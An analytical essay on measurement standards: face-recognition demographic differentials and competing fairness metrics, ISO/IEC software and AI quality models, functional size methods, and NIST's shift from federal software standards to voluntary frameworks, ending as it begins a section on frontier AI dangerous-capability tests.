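The 2019 study by Grother and colleagues, NIST IR 8280, is the main source of numbers on these differences. They ran 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people, taken from police bookings, immigration applications, visa applications and border crossings. Only the police records included race. For the other collections, the team used country of birth as a rough proxy for race, choosing 24 countries with relatively little long-distance immigration.

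Two confusions had made earlier claims hard to compare. Many reports of bias in face recognition cited studies of software that guesses a person's sex from a photograph, which is a different task. And most academic studies adjusted the threshold separately for each group until the false match rates were equal, then compared the false non-match rates. Suppose one threshold gives false match rates of 0.002% for one group and 0.02% for another. Resetting the threshold for each group to reach 0.01% removes that tenfold difference from the results. Most real systems use one threshold for everyone, so Grother and colleagues kept the threshold fixed and reported both error rates.

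False match rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10, and sometimes by more than 100. With the good-quality application photographs, they were highest for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia and lowest for Eastern Europeans. Several algorithms from China had low rates for East Asian faces, which suggests that the training photographs affect the rates. Women's false match rates were two to five times higher than men's. Rates were also higher for children and the elderly.

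False non-match rates usually differed between groups by a factor of less than 3, and the pattern varied with the type of photograph. In police photographs, black people had the lowest rates. In the lower-quality border photographs, people born in Africa and the Caribbean generally had higher rates than others. The study did not test for causes, but this contrast suggests that lighting and camera set-up contribute to the differences in false non-matches. Differences in false matches appeared even in good photographs, so better cameras alone would not remove them.

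Commentators drew different conclusions from the same report. Grother and colleagues found differences in most of the algorithms they tested, but noted as an important exception that some highly accurate search algorithms had differences too small to detect. *The Critics Were Wrong*, from the American technology policy think tank ITIF, stressed the exception, which does show that large differences are avoidable.

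They also pointed out that the tolerable size of a difference "has never been formally specified in any biometric application". There was therefore no acceptance threshold, as is the case for overall accuracy. For differences between groups, specialists had also not agreed on how to express the size of the difference.

### Rival measures of the same gap

Once a tester has error rates for every group, they may want one number that says how unequal those rates are. Scientists at Idiap, a Swiss research institute, proposed the Fairness Discrepancy Rate in 2020:

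fairness = 1 − [αA + (1 − α)B]

Here A is the largest difference between any two groups' false match rates, B is the same for false non-match rates, and α is the weight the user gives to false matches. A perfectly equal system scores 1. In 2021 NIST scientists proposed the Inequity Rate, which uses ratios:

inequity = Aᵅ × B¹⁻ᵅ

In this formula, A and B are each the highest group's rate divided by the lowest group's rate, and a perfectly equal system again scores 1.

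Howard and colleagues applied both measures to the error rates that NIST had published for 126 algorithms and eight demographic groups, and found both hard to interpret. The Idiap measure uses differences, which can hide large disparities in false match rates because those rates are usually tiny compared with false non-match rates. Suppose one group's false match rate is 0.001% and another's is 0.1%, while their false non-match rates are 1% and 1.1%. With equal weights, the Idiap measure gives 0.999, which looks almost perfect even though one group has a hundred times the false match rate of the other. NIST's measure, which uses ratios, gives 10.5. But a ratio has no upper limit, and it can't be calculated if the group with the lowest error rate had no errors.

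Ratios can also penalize the more accurate of two systems, as in this invented example of false match rates.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System X | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.009 points | 10 |
| System Y | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.1 points | 2 |

In a million comparisons for each group, X would produce 10 false matches for group 1 and 100 for group 2, while Y would produce 1,000 and 2,000. X is therefore fairer by difference, and Y is fairer by ratio. Both groups are safer with X, but a buyer who ranks systems by ratio would choose Y. People in group 2 may reasonably object, though, that almost all of X's errors fall on them. More data would not settle this, because difference and ratio measure different aspects of fairness.

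Howard and colleagues proposed a third measure, based on the Gini coefficient that economists use for income inequality. *A Comparison of Differential Performance Metrics* (2024), a study of speaker recognition, gives the formula for n groups:

G = n/(n − 1) × Σ|xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n² × mean)

The sum adds the differences in error rate x between all pairs of groups, counting each pair twice. The result runs from 0, when all rates are equal, to 1, when one group has all the errors. It still works when some groups have no errors. In the example above, X scores 0.82 and Y scores 0.33, so Y, the less accurate system, again gets the better score.

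NIST returned to the problem in 2022 with a draft report, IR 8429. Biometric Update's *NIST seeks feedback on measurement of biometric bias* reports that the agency added two criteria to the three that Howard's group had suggested for a good measure, and found that no candidate measure met all five. Its leading candidate was the worst group's error rate divided by the geometric mean of all the groups' rates. The geometric mean of n rates is the nth root of their product, so one very high rate raises it less than it would raise an ordinary average. Almost all algorithms scored between 1 and 2 for false non-matches, but for false matches they ranged from about 6 to over 300.

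NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, a web page whose tables date from March 2025, still lists five summary measures side by side. For false matches, it divides people into 50 groups, using five regions, five age bands and two sexes. Measures that depend on the worst group tend to rise as testers add groups, so scores from tests with different groupings aren't comparable.

Vendors can choose the figures that suit them. When the 2022 draft came out, Corsight announced that its algorithm had equal false match rates for black and white men and women. Across NIST's wider set of groups, the algorithm's false match rate for its worst group was 20.63 times the geometric mean. Both statements can be true because they cover different groups. Another vendor, Idemia, said its algorithm was more than twice as fair as the 20 most accurate competing ones, according to Biometric Update's *Idemia claims fairest facial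 verification among most accurate algorithms*. Such a claim means little unless the reader knows which measure of fairness the company used.

Small samples can also make error rates look unequal by chance. If a system makes three errors with one group and six with another of the same size, the ratio is 2, but chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about half the time. Schuckers (2023) complains that researchers have proposed several fairness measures but done little to apply statistical methods to them. *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification* (2024) accounts for sampling variation when judging whether a product treats groups unequally.

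In 2020, the ISO and IEC biometrics committee started work on a standard for demographic differences. Howard (2022) presented a draft and listed how to handle groups with no errors as an unresolved question. The final standard, 19795-10 (ISO/IEC, 2024), offers both the difference and the ratio for comparing two groups. For more than two groups, it offers the Gini coefficient and the worst rate divided by the geometric mean. *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) notes that the standard requires testers to report results for each group but does not prescribe a single measure of fairness.

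The committee did settle on common terms. It uses "differential performance" for a difference in error rates between groups, and NIST prefers "demographic differential" to "bias", a word that means different things to statisticians, sociologists and engineers. Publishing each group's rates lets readers calculate whichever measure they prefer. But a regulator who wants to limit the differences must choose a measure first, and with systems like X and Y that choice could determine which one passes. FIDO's 2024 requirements make a demographic evaluation optional.

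## Agreeing on words but not measures: software quality

The biometrics committee agreed on how to count errors, though it left others to set the pass mark. Engineers who wanted to standardize the quality of software in general agreed on less. They have had an international list of the qualities a program should have since 1991, but two evaluators can still follow the current standards without using any of the same measures.

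### From McCall to ISO

In 1977 Jim McCall and colleagues at General Electric wrote a model of software quality for the US Air Force. It divided quality into 11 "factors", including reliability, testability and maintainability, and divided each factor into criteria that an evaluator could try to score. Barry Boehm and colleagues published a rival model in 1978. Because nobody can observe maintainability directly, both models break it into parts until evaluators reach something they can count.

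The models used many of the same words but arranged them differently. McCall put testability at the same level as maintainability, while Boehm made it a part of maintainability. ISO and IEC followed Boehm on that point but divided the rest of maintainability differently.

| Model | What maintainability consists of |
|---|---|
| McCall, 1977 | Consistency, simplicity, conciseness, modularity, self-descriptiveness |
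| Boehm, 1978 | Testability, understandability, modifiability |
| ISO/IEC 9126 | Analysability, changeability, stability, testability |
| ISO/IEC 25010 | Modularity, reusability, analysability, modifiability, testability |

McCall used "self-descriptiveness" to mean that code is self-explanatory to programmers. In the latest ISO model, the term means that a product is self-explanatory to its users, and it has nothing to do with maintainability.

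ISO/IEC 9126, published in 1991, named six characteristics of software quality: functionality, reliability, usability, efficiency, maintainability and portability. Heitlager, Kuipers and Visser (2007) describe the standard as an international consensus on terminology. According to TU Eindhoven's *ISO 9126*, the 1991 version only suggested sub-characteristics, in an annex. An expanded version followed between 2001 and 2004. Its quality model was a full international standard, but the three parts containing measures were technical reports, which have a lower status, because the committee did not think the measures were mature enough. These reports proposed more than 250 measures, built from 80 basic quantities. Thirty-eight of the measures used the number of "functions", a term the reports never defined precisely.

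ISO/IEC 25010 replaced the model in 2011. It added compatibility as a characteristic and promoted security from a sub-characteristic, bringing the total to eight. The 2023 revision added a ninth and changed many of the names, as ISO explains in the foreword.

| | 2011 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Products covered | Software and computer systems | A wider range of information and communication technology |
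| Safety | No characteristic of its own | New characteristic with five sub-characteristics |
| Renamed characteristics | Usability, portability | Interaction capability, flexibility |
| Renamed sub-characteristics | User interface aesthetics, maturity | User engagement, faultlessness |
| Split in two | Accessibility | Inclusivity, user assistance |
| Other new sub-characteristics | – | Self-descriptiveness, resistance to attack, scalability |
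| Quality as users experience it | Model in the same document | Separate standard, ISO/IEC 25019 |

The five parts of safety are operational constraint, risk identification, fail safe, hazard warning and safe integration. The total number of sub-characteristics rose from 31 to 40. Some of the changes also affect meaning. According to a note in the draft of a companion standard, accessibility does not mean the same thing as the two terms that replaced it. Anyone comparing an evaluation from 2015 with one from 2025 therefore has to check the definitions as well as the names.

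### From maintainability to a number

The companion standard, ISO/IEC 25023, supplies measures for the qualities in the model. ISO (2026) has circulated a draft revision, which defines maintainability as the capability of a product to be modified effectively and efficiently by the people meant to maintain it. One of its five sub-characteristics is modularity, the capability to keep a change in one component from affecting others. One of the two measures for modularity is:

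X = 1 − A/B

Here B is the number of modules in the program and A is the number whose "cyclomatic complexity" exceeds a threshold. Cyclomatic complexity is roughly the number of points where the code branches, plus one, so a module with three simple "if" statements scores 4. Programmers generally find high-scoring modules harder to understand and test.

Suppose a program has 100 modules. Seventy score 10 or less, 20 score between 11 and 20, and 10 score more than 20. The result is 0.70 with a threshold of 10 and 0.90 with a threshold of 20. Under the draft, each project or organization chooses its own threshold, which may vary with the programming language or the type of module. The developer can also raise the result without changing any of the complicated code. Adding 100 trivial modules raises it from 0.70 to 0.85 at a threshold of 10.

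The draft does not define what result is good enough, because that depends on the product and its users. The current edition (ISO, 2016) does not define it either. This is reasonable in itself, since a pacemaker and a mobile game need different limits. But the draft also lets evaluators choose which characteristics to examine. For each one, it recommends a baseline set of measures, which evaluators may adapt or exclude if they justify doing so. Two companies could both truthfully report that they had evaluated maintainability according to the standard without having any numbers a buyer could compare.

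Some of the formulas would be poor measures even if everyone used them in the same way. The draft measures testability partly by the share of test cases that a product passes. That share depends on how good the product is and how hard the tests are, but testability should mean how easy the product is to test. The formula for resistance to hackers is the number of failed break-in attempts divided by the number of all attempts, so a tester could raise the score by adding weak attempts. The biometric spoofing standard avoids this problem by using the worst-case rate.

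A deeper difficulty is that people can use the same word for different ideas. Briand, Morasca and Basili (1996) observed that software researchers defined complexity, coupling and even size inconsistently. They thought many controversies were simply misunderstandings between people using one label, most often "complexity", for different concepts. A shared list of names does not prevent these misunderstandings and may hide them.

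### Whether people apply the model consistently

In *The use and usefulness of the ISO/IEC 9126 quality standard*, Al-Kilidar, Cox and Kitchenham (2005) described how they tried to use the older model to assess the quality of software designs in an experiment with 158 final-year students of computer science and engineering. The standard was supposed to cover intermediate products such as designs as well as finished programs. Both the students and the experimenters found that it was ambiguous, left out some aspects of quality, and had overlapping measures.

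Al-Kilidar and colleagues concluded that the standard was unsuitable for measuring the quality of designs, and that this cast "serious doubts" on its validity as a whole. The first conclusion follows more directly from their experience than the second, because evaluators can run and time a finished program, which gives them much more to measure than a design does. The experimenters had the same trouble as the students, though, so inexperience does not fully explain it. Weak measures also cause problems for research that relies on them. *Evaluation of effects of pair work on quality of designs* used ISO/IEC 9126 to compare designs by pairs with designs by individuals and got mixed results. With an unreliable measure, researchers can't easily tell whether such results mean that pair work makes little difference.

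Vetro', Zazworka and colleagues (2012) later measured the disagreement in an experiment, *Using the ISO/IEC 9126 product quality model to classify defects*. They took 78 reports of defects in a company's web application and asked six people to decide which qualities each defect affected. Three were master's students, and three were experienced engineers who were also co-authors of the study. Each person independently classified 52 defects and could choose more than one quality for each.

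The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (P − C) / (1 − C)

P is the proportion of cases on which two people agree, and C is the proportion on which they would agree by chance. If they agree on 70% of cases and would agree on 50% by chance, kappa is 0.4. Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0. Correcting for chance matters here because people chose "functionality" for almost four defects in five, so they would often have agreed by chance. The researchers used a version of kappa that counts overlapping choices as partial agreement.

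| | Lowest pair | Highest pair |
|---|---|---|
| Six main characteristics | 0.21 | 0.61 |
| 22 sub-characteristics | 0.13 | 0.49 |

By common rules of thumb, only one of the 12 comparisons on the main characteristics showed substantial agreement. Experience made no clear difference on the main characteristics, but the engineers agreed more than the students on sub-characteristics. Participants most often confused suitability with accuracy or operability.

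Vetro' and colleagues also wrote extra guidelines, which the six participants used for the second half of their defects. Agreement went down, and all six said the guidelines were not very useful. Everyone used the guidelines second, so tiredness or practice could have affected the result, but there's no sign that the guidelines helped.

The researchers still considered the model a solid foundation, provided that people used the main characteristics and were careful with the rest. They blamed much of the disagreement on sparse defect reports and on raters who did not know the product. In later meetings, the students settled all their conflicts and the engineers settled three of their four. This partly supports the researchers' explanation, but agreement within one group after discussion does not show that another group would reach the same answer. The study had only six raters and one application,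 so the safest conclusion is that broad categories were easier to apply consistently than narrow ones. The researchers expected slightly lower agreement with ISO/IEC 25010 because it has more sub-characteristics.

### The case for a shared checklist

Defenders of these models can reply that a list of qualities is useful even if nobody agrees on the numbers. A hospital ordering an appointment system might specify how fast it should be but forget to say how it should recover from a crash. Someone who goes through the ISO list will notice the omission. ISO and IEC give checking whether a set of requirements is complete as one purpose of their quality model for AI systems. For that purpose, it matters little whether an evaluator files a defect under suitability or accuracy, as long as someone notices it.

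A checklist still needs to include the important items. The software architecture site arc42 had complained that the 2011 model had no top-level category for safety, and welcomed the addition of one in 2023. People who relied only on the list during those 12 years might have overlooked safety.

Other people can also build measures on the shared vocabulary. Heitlager and colleagues needed to rate the maintainability of their consulting clients' software, but ISO/IEC 9126 contained no agreed way to do it. They kept its sub-characteristics, linked them to properties of the code such as size, complexity and duplication, and set their own thresholds. In Japan, Washizaki, Tsuda and colleagues (2018) turned many of the measures in the newer ISO series into a working evaluation method, applied it to 21 commercial products and published the results as a benchmark. They could compare the products because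 they had settled the details that the standards leave open and applied the same choices to every product. The shared vocabulary made their work easier to explain, but another team with different thresholds would produce a different benchmark.

### Functional size: one definition, several standard methods

Software engineers have come closer to agreeing on how to measure size, which customers use to estimate costs and compare suppliers. Counting lines of code is unsatisfactory because the same program can take 100 lines in one language and 1,000 in another. In 1979 Allan Albrecht of IBM proposed instead measuring what the software does for its users, in "function points". Other engineers disliked some of Albrecht's rules and devised their own.

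To deal with the rivalry, ISO and IEC first defined functional size, in ISO/IEC 14143, as the size of software measured by what users require it to do, regardless of how programmers build it. The standard also sets out what a counting method must have to qualify. ISO and IEC then adopted five methods as separate international standards: IFPUG, the British Mk II, the Dutch NESMA, the Finnish FiSMA and COSMIC. IFPUG descends directly from Albrecht's method, while an international group designed COSMIC partly to suit software that Albrecht's method handled badly.

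A small address book program that stores names, telephone numbers and email addresses shows how the methods differ. A user can add a contact or look one up by name, and the program shows an error message if either action fails. IFPUG gives points for each group of stored data and each thing the user can do. COSMIC gives one point each time a group of data enters the program, leaves it, or moves to or from storage.

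| Part of the program | IFPUG points | COSMIC points |
|---|---|---|
| Stored list of contacts | 7 | 0 |
| Add a contact | 3 | 3 (details in, record stored, message out) |
| Look up a contact | 3 | 4 (name in, record read, details out, message out) |
| Total | 13 | 7 |

The difference matters because the two totals, unlike kilopascals and millimetres of mercury, have no fixed conversion factor. Suppose the developer adds eight more kinds of look-up that use the same list. Each adds 3 IFPUG points and 4 COSMIC points, so the totals become 37 and 39. The COSMIC total, which was about half the IFPUG total, is now slightly higher.

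IFPUG scores are also harder to convert to COSMIC scores for larger programs, because IFPUG gives an input function 3, 4 or 6 points however much data it moves, while COSMIC has no upper limit. Two functions that both get 6 IFPUG points could get 8 and 40 COSMIC points, but a formula that uses only the IFPUG total would give them the same COSMIC score. Researchers have fitted conversion formulas to samples of projects, but the formulas differ from sample to sample. A company can use one for a rough estimate if its new projects resemble those in the sample. Conversions between hardness scales have the same limitation.

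Organizations had good reason to keep their own methods. A firm with ten years of records in IFPUG points can use them to estimate the cost of its next project, but to do the same with COSMIC it would have to recount its old projects. Approving several methods spared firms that recounting. Anyone who quotes a functional size must now name the method, and a buyer comparing bids must have all the suppliers use the same one. Once the buyer has chosen a method, trained counters have detailed rules to follow, which ISO/IEC 25023 does not provide for modularity.

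### Counting specified weaknesses

ISO (2021) published a much narrower quality standard, ISO/IEC 5055. It lists specific weaknesses in source code, and software tools scan the code for them. The tools produce a separate count for each of four characteristics: security, reliability, performance efficiency and maintainability. A typical security weakness is code that passes a user's input straight into a database command, which lets an attacker insert their own commands.

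According to *Measuring the Structural Quality of Software Systems* (2022), the list includes only weaknesses that its developers considered severe, meaning that an owner had to remove them to avoid damage to operations or excessive costs. The developers described each weakness independently of any programming language, partly because many of the worst ones involve bad interactions between several components.

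Excessive cyclomatic complexity is one of the maintainability weaknesses, with a suggested limit of 20. At that limit, the program with 100 modules has 10 such weaknesses, and another evaluator who scans the same code with the same tool and settings will also get 10. The developer can't lower this count by adding trivial modules, although they could lower the ratio in ISO/IEC 25023 that way. They could still report a lower figure by dividing the count by the program's size, so a buyer who compares densities needs to know how the supplier measured size.

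Counting weaknesses with these tools is repeatable, but it doesn't measure whether a program does what its users need, so a program with no listed weaknesses may still be useless. Different tools may miss different weaknesses, and the total counts a minor weakness the same as a disastrous one. The count is a procedure-defined quantity, like Rockwell hardness, and its value to a buyer depends on whether programs with high counts fail more often or cost more to maintain. Still, an evaluator who finds a weakness can point to the line of code for the developer to fix, which is much easier to act on than a score of 0.7 for modularity.

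### Extending the model to AI

ISO and IEC's AI committee took the broader approach in ISO/IEC 25059, a quality model for AI systems published in June 2023. European standards bodies adopted it unchanged the following year (ISO, 2024). The model keeps the general software characteristics and adds sub-characteristics for systems that learn from data and behave unpredictably. The first edition added five to the product model: user controllability, functional adaptability, robustness, transparency and intervenability. It also kept the general definition of functional correctness but added a note that AI systems do not usually give correct results in all circumstances.

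A second edition is in preparation. National bodies voted on the draft between December 2025 and March 2026, and CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 25059* (2025) reproduces much of its text. The draft follows the 2023 changes to the general model, adds a model for AI services and makes environmental sustainability a sub-characteristic of performance efficiency.

Several of the draft's definitions would be hard to turn into measurements:

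- **Controllability and intervenability.** User controllability is the degree to which a user can intervene appropriately and in time. Intervenability is the degree to which an operator can intervene in time to prevent harm. The draft puts the first under interaction capability and the second under security. An emergency stop button could reasonably count towards both, which is the kind of overlap that Al-Kilidar and colleagues found in the older standard.
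- **Robustness.** The draft defines this as the ability to maintain correctness "under any circumstances". Testers can only try some circumstances, so they would have to specify which ones before two laboratories could compare results.
- **Functional adaptability.** The committee itself warns that this does not run along a simple scale from bad to good, because a system that adapts more may also learn unhelpful behaviour.
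- **Environmental sustainability.** The definition describes a state of the ecosystem, which is not a property of any one AI system. A measurable version might specify the electricity a system uses for a given task.

These problems are in a draft, so the committee can still correct them. Its guidance on evaluating AI quality, ISO/IEC TS 25058, does not supply the missing details. The scope, quoted in AI Standards Hub's *Artificial intelligence — Quality evaluation guidelines for AI systems*, excludes exact metrics and thresholds because they vary between systems. ISO plans a second edition with a set of quality measures, so the AI committee may eventually agree on more than names. The general software standards also began with vocabulary and added measures later.

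These standards also define quality as how well a product meets the needs of its users and other stakeholders, which is different from whether it has dangerous capabilities. An AI model that writes working attack code on request could score very well for functional correctness. The draft includes safety and "societal and ethical risk mitigation", and its explanation of the latter mentions fairness, privacy and human control, among other things. But the draft has no category for how much a system could help someone carry out a cyberattack or build a weapon. A committee drawing up a taxonomy of dangerous-capability tests could borrow terms such as robustness and transparency from ISO/IEC 25059, but it would have to define the capabilities itself.

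## Why NIST moved from software standards to voluntary frameworks

ISO and IEC named the qualities of software and left most of the measuring to others. The United States government tried to go further in the 1970s and 1980s, when NIST, called the National Bureau of Standards until 1988, wrote computing standards for federal agencies to follow. NIST has since withdrawn nearly all of them, and its newer guidance on cybersecurity and AI lets each organization choose its own measures. Bryan Choi, a professor of law and computer science, argues in *NIST's Software Un-Standards* (2025) that NIST changed course because software experts do not agree on what good practice is. His main question is whether courts could use NIST's documents to decide when a software company has been careless.

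### Federal standards under the Brooks Act

Congress passed the Brooks Act in 1965, partly so that agencies could exchange programs and data and buy computers from competing suppliers. Under the act, the bureau developed uniform rules for the government's computers and published them as Federal Information Processing Standards (FIPS). *A Ten Year History of National Bureau of Standards Activities* (Burns and Radack, 1977) reports 27 standards in the first decade. Most dealt with simple matters such as magnetic tape, punched cards and codes for states and counties. Choi counts 97 new FIPS between 1976 and 1986, though that figure may include guidelines, which Burns and Radack list separately.

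Each standard took about three years if the government wrote it alone and five if the bureau adopted it from ANSI, the private American standards body. An ANSI committee typically spent a year agreeing on the scope and almost three more on the text. The bureau then adapted the result for federal use and sent it to agencies for comment.

Burns and Radack name four things that a mandatory standard needs: alternatives, a way to choose among them, a group that agrees to abide by the choice, and a way to make sure that it does. The bureau never had a way to make sure that agencies complied. The head of an agency could waive a standard after consulting the bureau. In 1971 the bureau proposed that agencies report regularly on which standards they were using, but five years later regular reporting had not begun.

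The number of new Federal Information Processing Standards (FIPS) fell sharply after the 1980s. NIST issued only seven between 1996 and 2015, and then none until 2024. It also withdrew most of the old ones. An archived copy of NIST's *Federal Information Processing Standards Publications*, which lists the standards in force in August 2009, begins at number 140-2.

### Programming languages

COBOL was the main programming language for business in the 1970s, but different manufacturers' compilers, which translate programs into machine instructions, could treat the same COBOL program differently. The bureau adopted ANSI's COBOL standard in 1972, four years after ANSI issued it, and in 1973 helped set up a service to test compilers against it. Burns and Radack report that the number of discrepancies fell by about a factor of ten. This kind of test has a clear result because a compiler either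 handles a test program as the standard requires or doesn't.

The bureau was much slower with other languages. Its standards for FORTRAN and BASIC came out in 1980, although FORTRAN dated from the 1950s and BASIC from 1963. Its standard for C did not come out until 1991. Part of the delay with FORTRAN came from ANSI's 1966 text, which was incomplete and inconsistent. The ANSI committee met again in 1967 to clarify it at the bureau's request. The need for a complete revision became clear only after two rounds of clarifications, in 1969 and 1971. The bureau also developed its own tests of FORTRAN compilers, but the work took eight years because money was short.

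In 1980 the bureau still told agencies to use only approved programming languages, then COBOL, FORTRAN and BASIC. Companies such as Microsoft and Apple were choosing newer languages that could do more. The bureau dropped the restriction by the mid-1980s and conceded that features outside the standards "can be very useful". Agencies increasingly bought commercial software, which had more features and cost less than programs written to federal rules.

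Choi presents this as a case of government failing to keep up with the market, and the dates support that. It is weaker evidence that experts could not agree, because ANSI's committees settled on a text for each programming language and the federal standards mostly adopted it.

### The software development process

The bureau also tried to standardize how people plan, write, document and test software. Its 1976 guidelines on documentation, FIPS 38, gave detailed instructions for every stage of a project. At a workshop six years later, the bureau acknowledged that many users did not know the guidelines existed. One participant blamed programmers for neglecting documentation, but more participants thought that documentation was not suited to standardization and that following FIPS 38 had not produced useful results.

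In 1983 the bureau published FIPS 101, a guideline on checking software, which recommended that developers prepare a detailed testing plan before writing any code. This approach works for bridges, but software customers often discover what they need only after trying an early version. Projects that fixed everything in advance tended to run late, go over budget and include features nobody wanted. Commercial firms ignored the advice and often produced better software for less money.

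FIPS 101 did not make testing uniform even among developers who followed it. Developers were to choose their methods according to the project's size, budget, schedule and importance, so two teams could follow the guideline and have no tests in common. A 1980 bureau guide said that the question of when a programmer has tested enough "unfortunately has no clear cut answer". Choi's explanation fits well here, because the bureau had studied testing carefully and published a great deal on it, but had neither an accepted practice to write down nor a measurement that could show which practice was best.

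### Encryption

Choi found nine FIPS still in force in late 2024, six of them on cryptography. Choi mentions three others only as drafts, but NIST (2024) had announced their approval that August, which brings the total to 12 and the number on cryptography to nine. The three new standards should resist attacks by future quantum computers. FIPS 203 lets two parties set up a shared secret key over a public channel, and FIPS 204 and 205 cover digital signatures.

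Choi attributes this success to the narrowness of the task. An encryption algorithm does one thing, so experts can compare candidates for strength and speed. NIST can hold an open competition, choose a winner and then test whether a company's product implements it correctly.

But even narrow standards can take a long time. NIST selected the algorithm for a fourth standard, FIPS 206, alongside those for the other three, according to wolfSSL's *wolfCrypt Now Supports Native Falcon anticipating FN-DSA Standardization*. In May 2026, *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure*, by Massimo, Kampanakis and colleagues, still described FIPS 206 as "forthcoming".

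Some narrow standards also failed. In the 1990s NIST published the design of the "Clipper Chip", which let the government hold master keys to people's messages. The design came from the National Security Agency (NSA), the American electronic intelligence service. Of the public comments, 318 were against it and 2 in favour, and hardly anyone adopted it. For its next general encryption standard, NIST ran an open competition that the NSA did not enter. It published the winning algorithm in 2001 as the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), which spread around the world. In 2006 NIST approved a random number generator that outside researchers soon suspected the NSA of sabotaging. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden in 2013 supported their suspicions, and NIST withdrew its approval.

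The Clipper Chip was as precisely specified as AES but failed because users didn't trust it, so a standard needs users' trust as well as a narrow task. Encryption also suits a common standard for a reason Choi gives little weight, which is that a sender and receiver need the same algorithm, whereas programming teams can each test in their own way.

### Frameworks in place of standards

In 2013 President Obama ordered NIST to write a framework for reducing cyber risks to critical infrastructure, and NIST published it a year later. The original Cybersecurity Framework grouped security work under five headings: identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. Version 2.0, released in 2024, added a sixth, "govern", which covers how an organization sets priorities for the other five. An organization describes what it does now in a "Current Profile" and what it hopes to do in a "Target Profile",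 and it chooses what the target includes.

Under one item in the framework, an organization can fix a newly discovered weakness in its systems or record it as an accepted risk. For details, the framework refers readers to a NIST catalogue of security controls, which lets the organization choose the metrics, how often to check and the deadline for repairs.

Organizations can also place themselves in one of four tiers, from "partial" (Tier 1) to "adaptive" (Tier 4). Higher tiers call for more formal policies and procedures. Suppose one company has an administrator who fixes serious flaws within a day but writes nothing down, while another has nobody looking for flaws. Both could reasonably call themselves Tier 1. A third company, with a thorough written procedure for fixing flaws within six months, could claim Tier 3 and still be easier to break into than the first.

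NIST states that the tiers in its Cybersecurity Framework are not levels of maturity, and it warns that talk of "compliance" with the framework can confuse people. Lawmakers have used it to judge compliance anyway. Under a 2018 Ohio law, a company has a defence against lawsuits over data breaches if its security programme reasonably conforms to a recognized framework such as NIST's. The law in effect treats the framework as a pass-or-fail standard, though the framework doesn't set a passing threshold.

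NIST followed the same approach in its 2022 framework for secure software development, which Microsoft heavily influenced, and in its AI Risk Management Framework of January 2023. Organizations that follow the AI framework "govern, map, measure and manage" their risks, but rely on human judgment to choose metrics and thresholds. These frameworks mainly supply vocabulary, one of the four levels of agreement.

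Evidence on whether such frameworks improve security is limited. Critics of an earlier NIST-based scheme for federal agencies point out that security incidents rose by more than 1,120% between 2006 and 2014, but more attacks or better reporting could also explain the rise. Choi sees no clear evidence that organizations that don't use the Cybersecurity Framework do worse than those that use it.

### Choi's argument and the rival explanations

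Government agencies are usually good at gathering expert knowledge, turning it into one rule and enforcing that rule nationally. Choi argues that this advantage disappears when the experts disagree. Some software engineers want detailed planning before anyone writes code, at least where lives are at stake. Others think it safer to build in short cycles and correct mistakes along the way, and many companies have their own methods. Nobody can reliably measure which approach leaves fewer faults. In an earlier essay, *Institutional Choice for Software Safety Standards* (2022), Choi also argues that putting more experts in a central agency would not help, because none of them understands the full complexity of software.

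Agencies with more power than NIST had similar trouble. The Food and Drug Administration, which can keep a medical device off the market, drafted a policy on software in 1987, never completed it and withdrew it in 2005. The Department of Defense required its programmers to use a language called Ada, but many projects ignored the rule and the department dropped it in 1997. The medical case supports Choi more than the military one does, because Ada had an agreed standard but programmers preferred other languages.

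One rival explanation is a 1995 law in which Congress told agencies to use standards from private consensus bodies. This probably helps explain why NIST withdrew its language standards, since ANSI already had its own. But the law still lets agencies write a standard where no suitable private one exists, and the bureau's advice on testing was already vague in 1983. The bureau also worked with industry before the law. Burns and Radack record that 20 of the first 27 federal standards were also voluntary industry standards.

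Auditors at the time put more weight on money and management. *The Federal Information Processing Standards Program* (1978), a report by GAO, which audits the government for Congress, blamed a lack of funds, poor management of resources and vague enforcement. It also found that the government relied too much on industry to develop standards, and that manufacturers sometimes delayed them. Burns and Radack's figures support much of this. The bureau received $20.6 million over ten years for all its work under the Brooks Act. Six large manufacturers dominated the industry committees because most users could not afford to take part. The government was the largest single buyer of computers but owned less than 10% of those installed, so manufacturers could disregard its preferences.

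These problems would have slowed the bureau down even if every expert had agreed. They explain what happened to the language standards better than Choi's theory does, but they don't explain why the guidelines on documentation and testing had so little effect after the bureau published them. More money would have produced the FORTRAN tests sooner, but it could not have produced a rule for when to stop testing, because nobody knew one.

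Money does affect what experts know, though. Metrologists reduced their disagreement over the Planck constant by building better instruments and looking for each other's mistakes, which took decades of funding. The bureau might have paid for large experiments comparing ways of developing software. Choi tends to attribute the lack of consensus to the nature of software, but some of it may come from a lack of research. NIST's face recognition tests show that it can standardize the measurement of software when it has the data and the task is narrow enough.

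Another possibility is that NIST kept its frameworks loose on purpose, to avoid stifling new technology and to draw companies in before asking more of them. Choi replies that NIST has studied software standards for over half a century and did not add objective measures when it revised the Cybersecurity Framework. That is evidence against NIST having planned to tighten the rules gradually, though it can't rule this out. NIST also had short deadlines, and collecting existing approaches is much quicker than deciding which is best. Choi accepts that this may be part of the explanation, but says NIST could have saved time by reusing its old standards if it had still believed in them. This point is weak, because guidelines from the 1980s would have been badly out of date.

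Choi thinks NIST might do better with AI. The core methods are mathematical, as in encryption, and a few companies lead the field, so NIST could find out what they actually do and publish it. Choi advises against idealized rules and says NIST must show developers a clear benefit from adopting its standards. The advice is sound, but the comparison with encryption is less convincing. Ordinary programs also follow exact rules, but the bureau could not work out from those rules how much testing the programs needed.

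## What dangerous-capability tests measure today

The leading AI companies already publish some of what Choi wants NIST to collect, including descriptions of many of their tests. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counts twelve companies with a published policy on severe risks. Testers mostly use four kinds of tests, which produce different kinds of results.

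### Four kinds of test

Question sets are the cheapest tests to run. The tester measures the share of questions a model answers correctly and often compares it with the score of human experts. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading models have outscored experts on questions about biological knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting. Testers can easily rerun the questions on each new model. However, experts write many of these questions in technical language, and a novice might not know what to ask or notice a wrong answer.

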